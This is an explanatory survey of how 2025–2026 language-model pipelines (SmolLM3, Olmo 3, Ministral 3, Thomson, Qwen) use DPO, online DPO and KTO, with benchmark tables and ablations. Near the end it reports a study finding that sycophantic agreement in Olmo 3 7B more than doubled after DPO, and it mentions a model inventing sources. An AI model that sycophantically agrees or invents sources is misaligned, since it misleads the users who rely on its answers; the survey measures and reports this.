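Current practice varies widely across four projects from 2025 and 2026: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Allen Institute's *Olmo 3*, Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026), and the family of models for legal, tax and news work in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Preference training | Source of the answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | APO, a variant of DPO | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | none |
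| Olmo 3 Think | length-normalised DPO | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | afterwards |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | length-normalised DPO | the same two models and a wider pool | afterwards |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | online DPO | the model itself | none |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | online DPO | the model itself | beforehand |
| Thomson | DPO in two stages | teacher models and the model itself | afterwards |

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each of 200,000 prompts, its developers had Qwen3 32B write the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers, so the label records only which model wrote each one. SmolLM3's developers independently chose the same pairing.

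The method applies the delta learning hypothesis, that even a weak preferred answer can be useful in a pair. *Olmo 3* reports a direct test on a development version of the model with 7 billion parameters. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered the model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that fine-tuning lowered the score because the preferred answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from.

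Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, used 259,922 pairs. About 125,000 came from the two Qwen models, another 125,000 from a pool of models whose answers a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from conversations with several turns. The first version of the judged pairs used newer models and a better judge than an older dataset, but did not improve on it. The average score on nine benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older pairs, probably because the newer models were all good and the two answers in a pair differed too little. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the score to 57.4.

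The Qwen pairs alone reached an average of 57.6, and both kinds together reached 60.4. About 70% of this last gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found an advantage in mixing sources. In one experiment, pairs from a single combination of models raised scores by 0.55 points on average, and pairs from many combinations raised them by 1.45. Again, most of the difference came from one benchmark.

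Scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores for competition mathematics were still rising. The Olmo team therefore treats dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that DPO can over-optimise within a single pass through the data.

The team also had to control for length, because Qwen3 32B usually wrote longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B. In the chat and multi-turn data, it kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which gave shorter answers, improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended up ahead.

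### What DPO added to Olmo 3 Think

The developers tested whether DPO was worth keeping by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without a DPO stage beforehand. All four versions started from the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
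| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGIEval (exams) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
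| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO alone raised seven of the ten scores, with the largest gains on LiveCodeBench (7.3 points) and the two mathematics tests (about 5 points each). It lowered IFEval by 2 points and left MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval by more than DPO had lowered it, but lowered scores on AIME 2024 and the two coding tests by 1.4 to 1.7 points.

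After reinforcement learning, the model that had first been trained with DPO did better than the one that had not on eight benchmarks and slightly worse on two, with an average lead of 2.2 points. DPO had also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct. This suggests that DPO widened the range of problems the model could solve and so gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward.

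Each result in the table comes from a single run. When the team evaluated the same models repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA. The gain on LiveCodeBench is therefore far too large to be noise in the evaluation. The drop on IFEval is less certain, but the 32-billion-parameter model also scored lower on that test after DPO. Repeated evaluation does not show how much the scores would change if the team trained the models again.

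The ablation also had no version that spent DPO's share of the resources on more reinforcement learning instead, although the version with DPO had an extra stage of training and extra data from a stronger model. More reinforcement learning might have helped, because the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving when its first run ended at 750 steps. Continuing to 2,300 steps raised its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1. On tasks that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, the 7-billion-parameter models with and without DPO ended at similar levels, so a longer run might also have narrowed DPO's lead on other tasks.

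DPO brought much larger gains in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, raising its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7 and its AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3, though a safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME 2025 score to 57.9 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 59.8.

These benchmarks show that DPO is useful in a modern pipeline, but not that it learned anyone's preferences accurately, because most of the benchmarks have checkable answers and most of the training labels were not judgements. A model can also pick up habits that its developers did not intend to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often versions of Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with a user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.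 Training on the Qwen pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the cheaper source of pairs had a drawback that the benchmark averages do not capture.

The training itself takes little compute. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a full run on about 209,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 Instruct dataset took about 40 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the answers.

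### Preparing a very large model for reinforcement learning

Thomson Reuters built its larger Thomson model from Qwen3.5-397B, which had already been post-trained. The team ran two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning.

For the first stage, a language model wrote questions from expert documents. The model being trained and several teacher models answered without seeing the documents, though for some answers a critic with access to the source guided the model's reasoning. A judge then chose between the answers using the source, which let it reject a fluent answer with a subtle error. Other pairs came from the structure of legal texts. For example, on a question about whether prosecutors have immunity, the preferred answer listed the rules the court had applied to that question, and the rejected answer listed rules from the same opinion about who else might be liable.

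The team chose the proportions of its data sources by training and testing many mixtures. The best mixture for the smaller model did worse on the large one than a mixture chosen by hand. The team then searched at full scale and found one that beat both. A data mixture that wins in small-scale ablations may therefore do worse than the alternatives on a large model.

After this stage, scores rose by 9.1% in multilingual tasks, 5.1% in reasoning, and 4.5% in safety and values, but fell by 2.9% in coding and 3.3% in writing. Reinforcement learning struggles to build skills that a model lacks, so the stage was meant to give it a broadly capable starting point, and the team accepted mixed results for that reason.

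The second stage prepared the model for long research tasks with search tools. The team broke finished research sessions into decision points, such as what to search for next, and paired a better and a worse choice at each. The pairs were meant to correct faults the team had seen, namely failing to use the tools and inventing sources. The earlier steps in each session were off-policy, but they gave the model practice with the tools before it had to explore by itself.

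### Online DPO as the last stage

Mistral uses DPO differently, at the end of training its Ministral 3 models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each pair of new answers from the current model, a reward model estimates the probability that the first is better. The loss uses that probability instead of treating one answer as the preferred one. Apart from Mistral's rescaling of β, this is the same as averaging the DPO loss over many labels for the same pair, so it doesn't push the margin between the two implicit rewards towards infinity. The best margin is 0.2 when the estimated probability is 55%, and 2.9 when it is 95%. The method depends on the accuracy of these estimates, and Mistral adjusts the reward model to improve it.

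Online sampling also exposes faults that a fixed dataset may not contain. Small models sometimes repeat themselves without end, and Mistral automatically counts any such answer as the loser. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage, after which the share of answers that ran on without end fell to 3.8%. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO. For its reasoning models, Mistral runs online DPO after reinforcement learning and hides the reasoning from the reward model, so that only the final answer is scored.

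### Developers that have moved away from DPO

Alibaba's Qwen models are an example of the shift towards reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 (2024) with DPO on about 150,000 preference pairs, then with online reinforcement learning. For the larger Qwen 3 models (2025), it instead used a recipe like that of DeepSeek R1. Lambert describes the R1 recipe in four steps: fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, more fine-tuning on the best answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning, which includes human preferences through reward models.

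The developers of several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 instead train separate specialist models, largely with reinforcement learning, and then train one final model on its own answers with the specialists as teachers. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Lambert's outline of this recipe has no DPO stage, though he stresses that methods still vary widely between developers.

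The companies behind the leading closed models disclose much less. Lambert says ChatGPT and Claude went through many rounds of training, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its full training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that training resembles DPO.

### Where KTO fits in

None of these pipelines uses KTO. SmolLM3's comes closest because it uses APO, one version of which is a special case of KTO. KTO appears more often in research. For example, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with KTO, DPO and ORPO. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, also supports KTO for applied fine-tuning.

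A likely reason is that developers who generate their own data can easily produce two answers to every prompt, so they have little need to learn from ratings of single answers. KTO is a more natural choice for a company that has only its users' ratings.

Some companies also run DPO training for their customers. OpenAI added it to its commercial fine-tuning service in December 2024 under the name preference fine-tuning, and Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, followed in 2025. Customers upload prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.
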